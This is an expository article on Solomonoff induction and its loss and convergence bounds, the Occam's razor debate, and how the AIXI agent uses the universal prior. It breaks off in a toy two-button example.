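# Solomonoff induction and the limits of predicting a sequence whose causes are hidden

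## Predicting a sequence that a trainer can break

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence will continue. It combines the predictions of every computer program that could have produced the data so far, giving shorter programs more weight. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, uses the method to make predictions and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that the method overcomes the main problems of earlier attempts to formalise inductive reasoning. But Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts that it is universal in any useful sense or that it gives a foundation to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations.

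Solomonoff induction predicts from the data alone, and whatever produces the data may not be part of them. For example, a trainer might send a predictor a long run of 1s, one at a time, and then send a 0.

The trainer could have sent that 0 for several reasons. The trainer may have secretly chosen the step before the start, say step 1,000, or may have decided afresh or tossed a coin at each step. Or the trainer may have meant to send 1 forever, but grew tired and hit the wrong key. The predictor receives the same symbols up to the break in all these cases.

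Philosophers have long used such cases. *The Problems of Philosophy* (Russell, 1912) describes a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and finally wrings its neck.

### Sequences, predictors, measures and breaks

Here, a sequence is a string of 0s and 1s that an observer receives one symbol at a time. Two symbols are enough because they can encode letters, pictures or measurements.

A predictor is a rule that takes the symbols seen so far and gives a probability for each possible next symbol. Sterkenburg defines it as a function from all finite binary strings to probability distributions over 0 and 1. The string is the only input, so the predictor can't use other information, such as the trainer's facial expression or the time, unless someone encodes it in the sequence.

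A measure assigns probabilities to whole finite sequences instead of to next symbols. The empty sequence has probability 1, and for every sequence x the probabilities of its two extensions add up to its own:

μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x)

If each symbol comes from a fair coin, a sequence of length t has probability 2^−t. So 111 has probability 1/8, and 1110 and 1111 each have probability 1/16. Predictors and measures carry the same information. Multiplying the probabilities a predictor assigns to each successive symbol of a sequence x gives its measure, μ(x). Dividing μ(x1) by μ(x) gives back the probability of a 1 after x, provided μ(x) is not zero.

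A break is the first symbol that departs from the pattern all earlier symbols followed. The pattern has to be stated, because any finite run of data fits many patterns. The tutorial *An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction* (2012) gives the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7. The next odd number is 9, but the formula 2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) also yields 1, 3, 5, 7 and then gives 33. A 33 in fifth place would therefore break the odd-number pattern but fit the formula. In the trainer's sequence, the pattern is "always 1", and the break is the first 0.

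### Where the cause of a break lies

A hidden cause determines the next symbol but cannot be deduced from the symbols already observed. The number in the envelope is a hidden cause because, after 500 1s, it could still be any number above 500. The result of the coin toss and the state of the trainer's hand are also hidden causes.

A cause counts as hidden here if it can't be seen in the data, even if someone could observe it another way. An assistant could open the envelope on the first day, and a doctor in the room might notice the trainer tiring some minutes before the slip. But nobody, including the trainer, can look up the result of the coin toss in advance. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) makes a similar distinction using the term "information vantage point", which means all the information in an observer's possession.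 Its example is an AI program that interacts with the world through a command line. The program can reach installed software and downloadable files, but not "someone else's private files", which resemble the envelope, or next year's stock market movements, which resemble the coin.

Hume's *Of Liberty and Necessity* contains an eighteenth-century precedent for the tired hand. A usually obliging person gives a peevish answer because he has a toothache or has not eaten. Hume also describes a stopped clock. A peasant can only remark that it does not usually go right, but a craftsman finds a grain of dust in the movement. Hume wanted to show that irregular events have regular causes, too small or remote for a casual observer to notice. He was not writing about prediction from a record of past behaviour, but the clock illustrates how an event can have a cause that such a record does not reveal,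 since the craftsman finds the dust by looking inside the case and could not have found it from a list of earlier ticks.

Rathmanner and Hutter point out that the laws of physics more or less settle the result of a coin toss once the coin has left the finger. Somebody who knew the exact starting conditions, including the local weather and the state of mind of the person catching the coin, could calculate it. On their view, people often call something random when they lack knowledge about it. The definition above applies whether or not the toss is truly random, because it depends only on whether the observed symbols determine the result.

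A cause that is absent from the data is easy to confuse with one that is present but hard to read. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, 2026) has examples of both, including two sequences whose regularity is in the data but takes more computation to find. The first lists all binary words in order (0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11 and so on) and joins them, so it begins 0100011011. A very short program produces it, yet it is as complex as a sequence can be by measures based on machines with a fixed, finite memory. The second, which Leshem shows to exist, is generated by a program that always finishes. Every predictor with a fixed, finite memory is wrong on it half the time in the long run, while a stronger predictor makes no errors.

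A source with two hidden internal states enters one of them at random at each step, with equal chances. In one state it sends 1 with probability 1/100, in the other with probability 99/100. An observer who learns the state before each symbol guesses wrong about once in a hundred steps, while one who sees only the symbols guesses wrong half the time, because the sequence is equivalent to a series of fair coin tosses. Leshem writes that the observed prefix "carries no information about the current state". More computation does not narrow the gap between the two observers, which Leshem calls the price of the hidden state and treats as a property of the source.

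Many sources fall between these extremes. If a state lasts for many steps, past symbols are evidence about it, so a predictor can keep a running estimate of the state without observing it.

### Programs, universal machines and computability

An algorithm is a procedure that leaves nothing to judgement, such as going through a list and noting the largest number so far. A program is an algorithm written for a machine. The machine stores it as a string of 0s and 1s, so a program is itself a string and has a length in bits.

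Alan Turing described the standard model of such a machine in 1936. The version suited to prediction has an input tape, a work tape for intermediate results, an output tape, and a finite list of fixed rules for reading, writing and moving. Ebtekar and colleagues add that the machine never overwrites a symbol on the output tape. A program can therefore represent an endless sequence, and the simplest such program is "write 1 forever".

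A universal machine is a computer that can run every program. It does this by reading a translating string, placed before the input, that makes it imitate another machine. *An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction* gives an invented example in which the string 1011000 makes the universal machine square numbers. To square 42, which is 101010 in binary, one enters 1011000101010. To square 43, one changes only the second part, to 101011. There are many universal machines, and the length of each program depends on which one is used.

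A sequence is computable if some program, given any step number, finishes with the symbol at that step. The requirement to finish matters because some programs run for ever, and no general procedure can identify them all in advance (the halting problem). A predictor's probabilities may have endless decimals, so Leshem requires a program that takes any string and desired accuracy and finishes with the probability to within that accuracy.

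A sequence can be computable even when the cause of its break is hidden. Suppose the number in the trainer's envelope is 1,000, so the sequence is 1 everywhere except for a 0 at step 1,000. The sequence is computable because a program needs to contain only that number to generate it.

### Bayes' rule on two hypotheses

A program, or a measure, can serve as a hypothesis about where the symbols come from. Bayes' rule says how belief should move among hypotheses as data x arrive:

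P(H | x) = P(x | H) · P(H) / [sum of P(x | H′) · P(H′) over all hypotheses H′]

P(H) is the prior, the belief in H before seeing the data. P(x | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if H is true. The left-hand side is the posterior, the belief in H after seeing the data.

Suppose an observer considers just two hypotheses about the trainer and gives each a prior of 1/2. Under Steady, the trainer always sends 1. Under Coin, the trainer tosses a fair coin for every symbol. Ten 1s arrive. Their probability is 1 under Steady and 1/1024 under Coin, so the posterior of Coin is

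(1/2 · 1/1024) / (1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 1/1024) = 1/1025.

Only Coin allows a 0 at step 11, and it gives that 0 a probability of 1/2. Coin's posterior after the first ten symbols is 1/1025, so the overall probability of a 0 is 1/2 · 1/1025, or 1/2050. If a 0 does appear, the posterior of Steady drops to 0 and that of Coin rises to 1.

The figure 1/2050 depends on the priors as well as the data. If the observer had started with a prior of 1/1000 for Coin, the probability of a 0 after the same ten 1s would have been about one in two million. Bayes' rule doesn't specify which prior to start from or which hypotheses to include. Solomonoff's universal prior is a proposed way to choose both.

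### Log loss

Predictors can be compared by their log loss. At each step, this penalty is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the symbol that occurred, measured in bits. A probability of 1/2 gives a penalty of 1 bit, and a probability of 1/1024 gives 10 bits. The penalty is zero if the predictor gave the symbol probability 1, and infinite if it gave it probability 0. The penalties along a sequence add up to minus the base-2 logarithm of the measure the predictor assigns to the whole sequence. Ebtekar and colleagues stress that this kind of scoring needs no assumption about where the data came from, so it applies even if an adversary chose them.

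The table below gives the losses in bits for ten 1s followed by a 0. The last row is the Bayesian predictor from the calculation above, which averages the two hypotheses.

| Predictor | Ten 1s | The 0 at step 11 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady alone | 0 | infinite | infinite |
| Coin alone | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Steady and Coin, prior 1/2 each | just under 1 | just over 11 | 12 |

The averaging predictor does almost as well as Steady while the pattern holds. Its loss at the break is large but finite, and its total loss ends up one bit higher than Coin's.

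### Naming a symbol and giving its probability

In some theories of prediction, a predictor guesses 0 or 1 and is judged by how many errors it makes, while in others it gives probabilities. A predictor can do well by one standard and badly by the other, and much of the argument about breaks depends on which standard a person has in mind.

Suppose the trainer with the fresh choice draws a ball at each step from a bag of ninety-nine white balls and one black, puts it back, and sends 0 if it was black and 1 if it was white. A predictor that always guesses 1 is right 99 times in 100 but misses every 0. A predictor that gives 0 a probability of 1/100 at every step guesses no better, because it always gives 1 the higher probability. But its probabilities are exactly right, so its average log loss is only about 0.08 bits per symbol. A predictor that put the chance of a 0 at one in a million would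 average about 0.2 bits, and one that put it at 1/2 would average 1 bit.

Sterkenburg's formal criterion for right probabilities is that the predictor's probabilities approach those of the measure that governs the data. The bag supplies such a measure, but with the envelope it is less clear which measure to use. If the measure includes the number inside, it puts all its probability on one sequence, so giving the right probability amounts to naming the next symbol. If the measure describes only how trainers tend to choose their numbers, a predictor can give the right probability without being able to name the next symbol.

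Rathmanner and Hutter treat probability as a degree of belief that depends on what the believer has observed. In their example, two gamblers, Fred and Scott, lose at the same roulette table. Fred blames bad luck, while Scott, who has heard rumours of corruption among the staff, suspects foul play. Both can be reasoning properly. Similarly, the assistant who has opened the envelope and the predictor that has only the 1s may assign very different probabilities to the next symbol without either making a mistake.

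Suppose a trainer has sent a predictor a thousand 1s and nothing else, and the trainer's reasons for continuing or stopping are hidden. Can Solomonoff's method, or any other, predict the step at which the 0 will come? Whether or not it can, what probability should the predictor give to a 0 at the next step, and what would make that probability right?

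## Solomonoff's universal prior and what is proved about it

Bayes' rule needs a prior, which is a set of starting beliefs. Solomonoff's universal prior, written M, is a single prior meant for every sequence. Proofs establish limits on how much a predictor using M can lose, but there is a dispute about why those proofs work.

### From Dartmouth to Levin

Solomonoff studied physics in Chicago, where he knew the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who was seeking a kind of probability based on logic alone. In 1956 Solomonoff spent the summer at the Dartmouth College meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name. John McCarthy, one of the organisers, argued there that every mathematical problem comes down to finding an input that makes a given machine print a given output. Solomonoff asked how that could cover the problem of continuing a long sequence of symbols.

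In *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, Grace Solomonoff quotes Ray Solomonoff's recollection of the answer McCarthy gave the next day. McCarthy asked him to imagine exploring an old house and finding a computer that was printing the sequence in question. Once the computer had printed every known symbol correctly, it would seem a safe bet that its next one would be right too. Solomonoff found this intuitively reasonable. But many programs print the same beginning and then differ, and McCarthy's answer gives no way to choose among them.

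That same summer, Solomonoff (1956), in *An Inductive Inference Machine*, sketched a machine that would learn to predict from worked examples. A 1960 report then set out a way to weigh sequences by their descriptions, where a description is a program that prints the sequence. If the shortest binary description of a sequence has n digits, the sequence gets probability 2^−n.

*Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011) describes the technical problems with this rule. If each of the 2^n binary strings of length n has weight 2^−n, the weights for each length add up to 1, and the weights of all strings add up to infinity. The rule also produces only powers of two, and it ignores every description except the shortest. Solomonoff's two 1964 papers dealt with these problems in a somewhat makeshift way. Around 1970 Leonid Levin, a student of the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov,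 found the clean definition used today. Kolmogorov had independently proposed the length of the shortest program as a measure of complexity, which is why the measure is named after him rather than Solomonoff.

### The definition

Solomonoff's universal prior, M(x), is the probability that a universal machine's output begins with x when fair coin tosses determine its input bits. The machine reads its input one bit at a time and never erases what it has written.

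A particular program p with length ℓ(p) comes up with probability 2^−ℓ(p), so the same quantity is a sum:

M(x) = sum of 2^−ℓ(p) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

A program is minimal for x if no shorter initial part of it makes the machine write x. Without this condition, the sum would count p, p0, p1, p00 and so on as separate programs, even though the machine has written x by the end of p in every case.

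To predict, divide. After x, the probability that the next symbol is a is

M(a | x) = M(xa) / M(x).

This is Bayes' rule with programs as hypotheses. The prior of a program p is 2^−ℓ(p), where ℓ(p) is its length in bits, and its likelihood is 1 if its output agrees with the data and 0 otherwise. Every program that agrees with the data stays in the sum, but a program ten bits longer than another has 1/1024 of the weight.

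In practice the shortest program accounts for much of M(x). Gács and Vitányi state that if the shortest program for x has L bits, then −log₂ M(x) is at most L and at least L − 2 log₂ L. If L is 100, for example, −log₂ M(x) is between about 87 and 100.

### Five invented programs

Imagine a machine that accepts only the five programs below and reads a whole program before it writes anything.

| Program | Input | Length in bits | Weight | Output |
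|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 8/16 | 1 forever |
| B | 10 | 2 | 4/16 | 10 repeated forever |
| C | 110 | 3 | 2/16 | 110 repeated forever |
| D | 1110 | 4 | 1/16 | 1110, then 1 forever |
| E | 1111 | 4 | 1/16 | 11, then nothing more |

Programs A and D behave like two different trainers. Both send 1s for the first three steps, but D breaks the pattern at step 4. In this example, the actual trainer sends 1, 1, 1, 1.

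| Seen so far | Programs that agree | Their weight | Chance of 1 next | Chance of 0 next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | A, B, C, D, E | 16/16 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E | 16/16 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 11 | A, C, D, E | 12/16 | 3/4 | 1/6 |
| 111 | A, D | 9/16 | 8/9 | 1/9 |
| 1111 | A | 8/16 | 1 | 0 |

For example, after 11, A and D lead to a 1 and have a combined weight of 9/16. Dividing by the total weight of 12/16 gives 3/4.

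The log losses for the four 1s are 0, 0.415, 0.415 and 0.170 bits, which add up to exactly 1 bit, the length of program A. If the fourth symbol had been a 0, its loss would have been 3.17 bits, for a total of 4 bits, the length of program D. In both cases the total loss equals the length of the program that generates the sequence, and most of D's loss comes from the symbol that breaks the pattern.

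Here the probability of another 1 reaches 1 after four 1s because only A is left. On a real universal machine, infinitely many programs output any given number of 1s and then do something else, so M always keeps the probability of another 1 below 1.

### Chance and the mixture form

Every program in the sum is deterministic, but M can still represent a trainer who tosses a coin, because the machine can get randomness from its input. Suppose a program of c bits makes the machine copy the rest of its input to the output. For the machine to write a sequence x of n symbols this way, its input has to be that program followed by x. This input has weight 2^−(c+n), which equals 2^−c times 2^−n, and 2^−n is the probability of x under a fair coin. So M includes the hypothesis that the trainer tosses a fair coin, with weight 2^−c.

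The same trick works for biased coins and for more complicated random sources. One can therefore write the prior as a weighted average over probabilistic hypotheses:

ξ(x) = sum of 2^−K(ν) · ν(x) over all hypotheses ν

K(ν) is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program that computes ν. A program is self-delimiting if the machine can detect where it ends without an end marker, so no such program is the beginning of another. A sequence of coin tosses can therefore begin with at most one such program, so the weights sum to at most 1.

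Hutter (2006) explains in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* that M and ξ agree up to a constant factor, and researchers often use them interchangeably, as *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) does. In 2013, Wood, Sunehag and Hutter proved a stronger result that removes the constant factor. Each universal machine's M is exactly a mixture of this kind for some choice of weights, and each mixture with suitable weights is the M of some universal machine. This theorem matters later, in the dispute over simplicity.

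### Why some probability goes missing

In the toy case, M(11) is 12/16, but M(110) and M(111) add up to only 11/16. The missing 1/16 is the weight of program E, which writes 11 and then nothing more. M is therefore a semimeasure, not a measure. After 11, the chances of a 0 and a 1 add up to only 11/12.

The halting problem makes it impossible to exclude all programs like E, and for the same reason no program can list all the computable measures and nothing else. Levin solved this by enlarging the set of hypotheses to include semimeasures that a program can approximate from below, with estimates that never go down. A program can list all of those, and M is one of them, although M is not computable.

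Solomonoff welcomed Levin's framework but never liked the missing probability. According to Gács and Vitányi, he kept rescaling M so that the probabilities of the two possible next bits added up to 1, and argued about it for years with Levin and the mathematician Robert Solovay. The rescaled M can no longer be approximated from below. Solovay also proved, in about 1992, that any rescaling must change the relative probabilities of some continuations by more than any constant factor. In 2008 Solomonoff proved in reply that, for data from a computable measure, the expected size of these changes falls quickly towards zero as the sequence grows. The missing probability has little effect on the proofs below, which also work for semimeasures.

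### Dominance

All the main results about M follow from dominance. For every computable measure μ and every finite sequence x,

M(x) ≥ 2^−(K(μ) + c) · μ(x),

where c depends on the machine but not on μ or x. However improbable M makes a sequence, it can't be more than a fixed factor below what μ makes it.

The proof uses the mixture form. ξ(x) is a sum of nonnegative terms, one of which is 2^−K(μ) · μ(x), so ξ(x) is at least as large as that term. The constant c accounts for replacing ξ with M.

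Gács and Vitányi give a version in terms of machines. For any other machine T, the universal machine has a translating string r that makes it imitate T. The first coin tosses spell out r with probability 2^−ℓ(r), and the universal machine then processes the remaining tosses as T would. So M(x) is at least 2^−ℓ(r) times the probability that T writes x.

### The total loss on a computable sequence

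Suppose that a program p of ℓ(p) bits produces the trainer's whole sequence. Then p, or some initial part of it, is in the sum for every beginning of that sequence, so M never falls below 2^−ℓ(p). The log losses along a sequence add up to −log₂ M(x), and therefore

total log loss ≤ ℓ(p).

For the shortest such program, this is at most K(sequence) + c. The bound holds however long the sequence runs, just as the toy predictor never lost more than 1 bit on program A's output.

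The log-loss bound also limits wrong guesses. Whenever M gives the symbol that comes next a probability of 1/2 or less, the loss is at least 1 bit, so this can happen at most K(sequence) + c times. Hutter derives a related bound from the fact that 1 − a is never more than −ln a. The gap between 1 and M's probability for the right symbol, summed over all steps, is at most ln 2 (about 0.69) times the length of the shortest program.

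For a run of 1s with a single 0 at step n, the program needs a fixed set of instructions plus the number n. By a formula in Hutter's paper, a self-delimiting code for n takes at most about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits, plus a constant. Leaving out the constant, this is 17 bits for a break at step 1,000, 29 bits at step 1,000,000 and 40 bits at step 1,000,000,000. M's total loss over the infinite sequence is therefore at most 40 bits plus a constant when the break comes at step 1,000,000,000.

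### Convergence to the right probabilities

When the trainer uses chance, no predictor can have a finite total loss, because even the right probabilities lose something at every step. The useful comparison is between M's probabilities and those of the measure μ that governs the data. Let d be the difference between them at some step, for the symbol 1. In 1978 Solomonoff proved that the expected total of d² over all steps is finite:

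expected sum of d² ≤ (ln 2)/2 · (K(μ) + c)

The proof has three steps.

1. By dominance, M's total log loss on any sequence exceeds μ's by at most K(μ) + c bits. The expected excess obeys the same limit.
2. The expected excess is the sum of the expected excesses at the separate steps. By a standard inequality (Pinsker's), a difference of d at one step costs at least 2d²/ln 2 bits on average.
3. So the sum of 2d²/ln 2 has an expected value of at most K(μ) + c. Multiplying both sides by (ln 2)/2 gives the result.

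Because the sum of d² over all steps has a finite expected value, d² converges to zero with probability 1, and so M's probabilities converge to those of μ. If K(μ) + c is 100 bits, for example, the expected sum is at most 35, and the expected number of steps at which M is off by 0.1 or more is at most about 3,500.

Gács and Vitányi illustrate the theorem with a sequence that has the binary digits of π in its even positions and random digits in its odd positions. The probability M assigns to a 1 approaches 1/2 at the odd positions and the correct value, 1 or 0, at the even positions.

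For the trainer who draws balls from a bag with one black ball in a hundred, M's probability for a 0 approaches 1/100, but M still cannot predict which draws will produce the black ball. The theorem guarantees only that M will come to predict as well as someone who knows μ. If the next symbol is uncertain under μ, it will also be uncertain under M.

### Loss against any rival

The bounds so far assume something about the data. A third bound assumes nothing about them and instead compares M with another predictor. Let ρ be the measure that belongs to any computable predictor. On every finite sequence x, M's total log loss minus the rival's is

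log₂ (ρ(x) / M(x)) ≤ K(ρ) + c.

This again follows directly from dominance. M's total loss exceeds a rival's by at most the number of bits it takes to describe that rival, even if an opponent picks the symbols. Sterkenburg proves the same result for any weighted average of predictors, with −log₂ of the rival's weight as the limit. For example, the two-hypothesis predictor in the earlier table gave Coin a weight of 1/2, and it lost 12 bits where Coin lost 11.

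Suppose a rival predictor uses the fact that the trainer picked the number in the envelope at random from 1 to 1,024. Whatever the number is, the rival gives the resulting sequence probability 1/1024 and loses 10 bits in total. M starts without this information and loses at most 10 bits plus the length of a program that expresses it. The rival's only advantage is more accurate probabilities, since it can't identify the step either.

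M can still have a higher loss than some other predictors. As *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points out, a machine that only writes 0s has no loss on a sequence of 0s, while M always has some. The gap is guaranteed to stay below a fixed number of bits.

The bound also covers predictors that statisticians commonly use, such as Laplace's rule. Under that rule, the chance of another 1 after a run of n 1s is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Its total loss on the run is log₂(n + 1) bits, which is about 20 bits after a million symbols and keeps growing. M's total loss on the same run never exceeds the length of the program "write 1 forever". On data from a coin whose bias no program can compute, the earlier bounds don't apply, but M's total loss still exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most the length of a program for the rule. Hutter argues from this that M is at least as good as every computable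 mixture, apart from an additive constant.

### What the bounds do not promise

These are all bounds on totals. They don't say when the losses come, and in particular they don't say that the losses come early.

For the trainer whose only 0 is at step 1,000,000, the total loss is at most 29 bits plus a constant, but the proof does not constrain how that loss is distributed across steps. A predictor could satisfy the bound while losing 5 bits on the first few symbols, almost nothing over the next 999,000, and the rest at the 0.

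Hutter writes that on any computable sequence M predicts the next digit with high probability "after having seen the first few digits". This fairly describes his examples, an endless run of 1s and the digits of π and e, but the bound doesn't guarantee it for every computable sequence. On the trainer's sequence, M can give a 1 a probability close to 100% at step 1,000,000 when the actual digit is different.

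An observer also cannot work out how much loss is still to come. After a thousand 1s, the true sequence may be 1s forever, 1s with a break at step 1,001, or 1s with a break at a step whose number takes ten thousand bits to write. These sequences have the same first thousand symbols, but their complexities are very different, so they allow very different total losses. Even given a complete description of the sequence, no general procedure can compute its complexity, K.

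The convergence theorem has similar limitations. Gács and Vitányi say that the expected squared error falls faster than 1/n, but only "provided the expectation is 'smooth'". Without that condition, the errors may be rare and large instead of steadily shrinking. The theorem also requires μ to be computable, and it holds with probability 1, not on every sequence. Sterkenburg notes that for any two versions of M, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other.

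### The choice of machine

There are infinitely many universal machines, and each has its own M. The invariance theorem limits how much the choice can matter. If U and V are universal machines, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

The proof uses a translating string, c bits long, that makes U imitate V. Putting this string in front of the shortest program for x on V gives a program for x on U that is c bits longer. The shortest program for x on U is therefore at most c bits longer than the shortest on V. By the same reasoning, M_U(x) is at least 2^−c times M_V(x). If the translating strings in both directions are 10 bits long, the two priors differ by at most a factor of 1,024 on any sequence, and their total losses differ by at most 10 bits.

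Hutter calls a value of 100 for c reasonable, and "maybe even" 2^30, but not 2^500. Even 2^30 is generous, since it is about a billion. The theorem does not require c to be small. One can build a universal machine that imitates an ordinary one only if its input starts with a particular string of 1,000 bits, and otherwise writes 0s forever. Every theorem above holds for its M. But this M gives a first symbol of 1 a probability of at most 2^−1000, so it loses at least 1,000 bits on the trainer's first 1. After that, its predictions match the ordinary machine's exactly.

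Sterkenburg explains that it also matters whether the machines or the sequence is chosen first. For any two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per symbol shrinks to zero as the sequence grows. But once the sequence is fixed, one can find two machines for which the difference is as large as one likes. Someone who has seen a thousand 1s and wants the probability that the next symbol is 0 is in the second situation, and different machines can give very different answers.

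Hutter accepts that predictions for short sequences "can be arbitrary". He suggests putting all our scientific knowledge in front of the data and predicting the continuation of the combined string, which is long enough to make the choice of machine matter less. This helps only among machines he would count as reasonable, and the theory has no definition of a reasonable machine.

For a long time, Solomonoff thought the dependence on the machine was a serious flaw and looked for an objective choice. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, reports that Solomonoff later accepted the choice of machine as a subjective part of the prior information. A common reply to the problem is that different versions of M converge in the long run. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) objects that M is not computable, so anyone using it must approximate it, and different computable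 approximations do not always converge.

### Does simplicity explain the success?

Supporters of Solomonoff induction often present it as an exact version of Occam's razor. Hutter builds the prior from two old principles. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the observations, so every hypothesis gets a weight above zero. Occam advised preferring simple explanations, so the weight falls as complexity rises. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an account of the AIXI model, calls Occam's razor the key concept for solving induction problems.

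Some writers treat the convergence theorem as evidence for Occam's razor. Sterkenburg's 2016 paper describes this argument, which appears in several places, including the standard textbook by Li and Vitányi: Solomonoff's predictors prefer simple continuations and are reliable in essentially every case, so predictors that prefer simplicity are reliable.

His reply uses the theorem that every M is a Bayesian mixture. Any Bayesian mixture converges to the truth if the truth is among its hypotheses, whatever their weights. Solomonoff's predictors include every source that a program can at least approximate from below, so they succeed when the source is of that kind. On this reading, the argument shows that a predictor built on the assumption that the source is computable in this weak sense does well when that assumption is true. It gives no independent reason to think that simpler hypotheses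 are more likely to be right.

In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg notes that the proofs of convergence use M's dominance over every computable measure, but not the greater weight it gives to shorter programs. He also notes that one can get the same class of priors by feeding universal machines something other than fair coin tosses, and the link between short programs and high probability then disappears. He attributes good prediction to "universal dominance" and doesn't see what Occam's razor adds to it.

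The mathematics supports him here. Gács and Vitányi, who admire the theory, also note that Solomonoff's 1978 proof relies only on dominance and works for any countable family of measures. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* goes further and proves that some semimeasures dominate all the others in Levin's class and have the same optimality properties as M, yet are not Solomonoff priors for any universal machine.

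Defenders reasonably answer that simplicity sets the size of the bounds. The guarantee for each hypothesis depends on its weight, and with the universal weights the bound is K(μ) bits. Hutter shows that no other prior with a short program of its own can improve on this by more than a constant, for any μ. Nor can anyone entirely avoid favouring some hypotheses over others. Weights over infinitely many hypotheses must add up to at most 1, so no more than a million hypotheses can have a weight of one in a million or above. Nearly all long programs must therefore get very little weight, although any particular long program could get a lot.

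Simplicity therefore matters, but less than the slogan implies. Dominance explains why M converges at all, while the weights determine how much it may lose first, which is what matters on finite data. But M favours simple hypotheses only in the sense that it favours those its machine can express briefly. On the strange machine with the 1,000-bit string, "write 1 forever" is a complicated hypothesis. The theorems don't address whether hypotheses that are simple for a given machine are also more likely to be true of the world.

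The same disagreement has come up over neural networks. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) connects learning in such networks with Solomonoff's ideas. It studies networks that compute functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, and finds that networks with randomly chosen settings tend to compute functions that a standard compression method can describe briefly. The paper describes this as similar to Solomonoff induction, since every function remains possible and simple ones are exponentially more likely. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but doubts that the comparison explains much. Every predictor favours the sequences that some method of description makes short, and so has a simplicity bias of some sort. An explanation would have to show why this particular bias suits the data that people give to neural networks.

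None of this is an attack on Occam's razor in general. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) quotes a 2025 paper in which Sterkenburg himself defends a version of the razor using statistical learning theory, the mathematics of learning from examples. He stresses that this defence doesn't assume that the best hypothesis is simple. The 2026 paper calls the razor's relevance to science outside that theory "obscure", partly because the word "simplicity" is so vague.

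## How AIXI predicts with the universal prior

Unlike a predictor that only observes its sequence, AIXI also acts, and its actions can change what comes next. Marcus Hutter built the model by letting every program in the universal prior read the agent's actions, then adding a rule for choosing actions. Some prediction guarantees still hold, but only for the actions AIXI actually takes.

### The cycle of action, observation and reward

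In each cycle, AIXI sends an action to its environment, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between zero and a fixed maximum. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history.

The environment is everything AIXI interacts with. If a trainer reads AIXI's actions and types in rewards, the trainer and the keyboard are both part of the environment, and AIXI has to predict them together. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter expects that humans will eventually be the environment and will use rewards to dictate what is good and what is wrong.

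He models the agent and the environment as two machines that share only the tapes carrying actions and replies. Each also has a work tape that the other can't read. The number in the trainer's envelope would be on the environment's work tape. Like the plain predictor, AIXI has to work from what the trainer sends, but it can also try an action and see how the trainer responds.

### The AIXI equation

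Suppose that AIXI is about to act in cycle k and plans ahead to cycle m, its horizon. Write a for actions, o for observations and r for rewards. AIXI's next action is

argmax_aₖ Σ_oₖrₖ max_aₖ₊₁ Σ_oₖ₊₁rₖ₊₁ … max_aₘ Σ_oₘrₘ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · W

where

W = sum of 2^−ℓ(q) over all programs q that output o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ when given a₁ … aₘ.

The equation is easiest to read from the inside out, starting with W. Each program q is a complete hypothesis about the environment. It reads actions and writes observations and rewards, and its output in any cycle can depend only on the actions up to that cycle. W is the combined weight of the programs that reproduce the history so far and then produce one particular future. The weights are the same as in M.

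The factor (rₖ + … + rₘ) is the total reward in that future. Each Σ averages over the environment's possible replies, since AIXI can't choose them, and each max selects AIXI's best action. Averaging and maximising alternate because AIXI will see each reply before it chooses again. Its plan can therefore include conditions, such as switching to another action if the rewards stop.

Dividing these totals by the combined weight of all programs that agree with the history would turn them into expected rewards. Hutter leaves the division out because it would not change which action scores highest.

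Some programs stop producing output before the horizon, so they contribute to no complete future. Their weight is the semimeasure's missing probability. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines the consequences of treating this missing probability as the chance that the agent dies.

AIXI takes its actions as inputs in this equation and does not predict them, so only the environment's replies are evidence for or against a program. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that also predict their own actions. For those agents, a choice can be evidence about how similar agents will behave.

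Hutter regards the horizon as the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. An agent that looks one move ahead plays bad chess, because the reward comes at the end of the game. But an infinite horizon can also lead to bad choices. In one of his examples, an agent that works for √l days in a row can then take l days of holiday. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. An agent that lives forever can always earn a longer holiday by working a little more first, so it never takes a day off. Many versions of AIXI avoid this by discounting, or giving later rewards less weight.

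### A choice between two buttons

Suppose that AIXI can press Left or Right and observes only its rewards, and that its machine accepts only three programs. AIXI has pressed Left three times and received a reward of 1 each time.

Under Plain, the trainer always gives a reward of 1 for Left and 0 for Right. Under Generous, it always gives 1 for Left and 2 for Right. Under Stop, it behaves as under Plain for three cycles and gives no reward after that.

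| Program | Length in bits | Weight | Reward for Left in cycle 4 | Reward for Right in cycle 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2 | 4/16 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous | 3 | 2/16 | 1 | 2 |
| Stop | 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0 |

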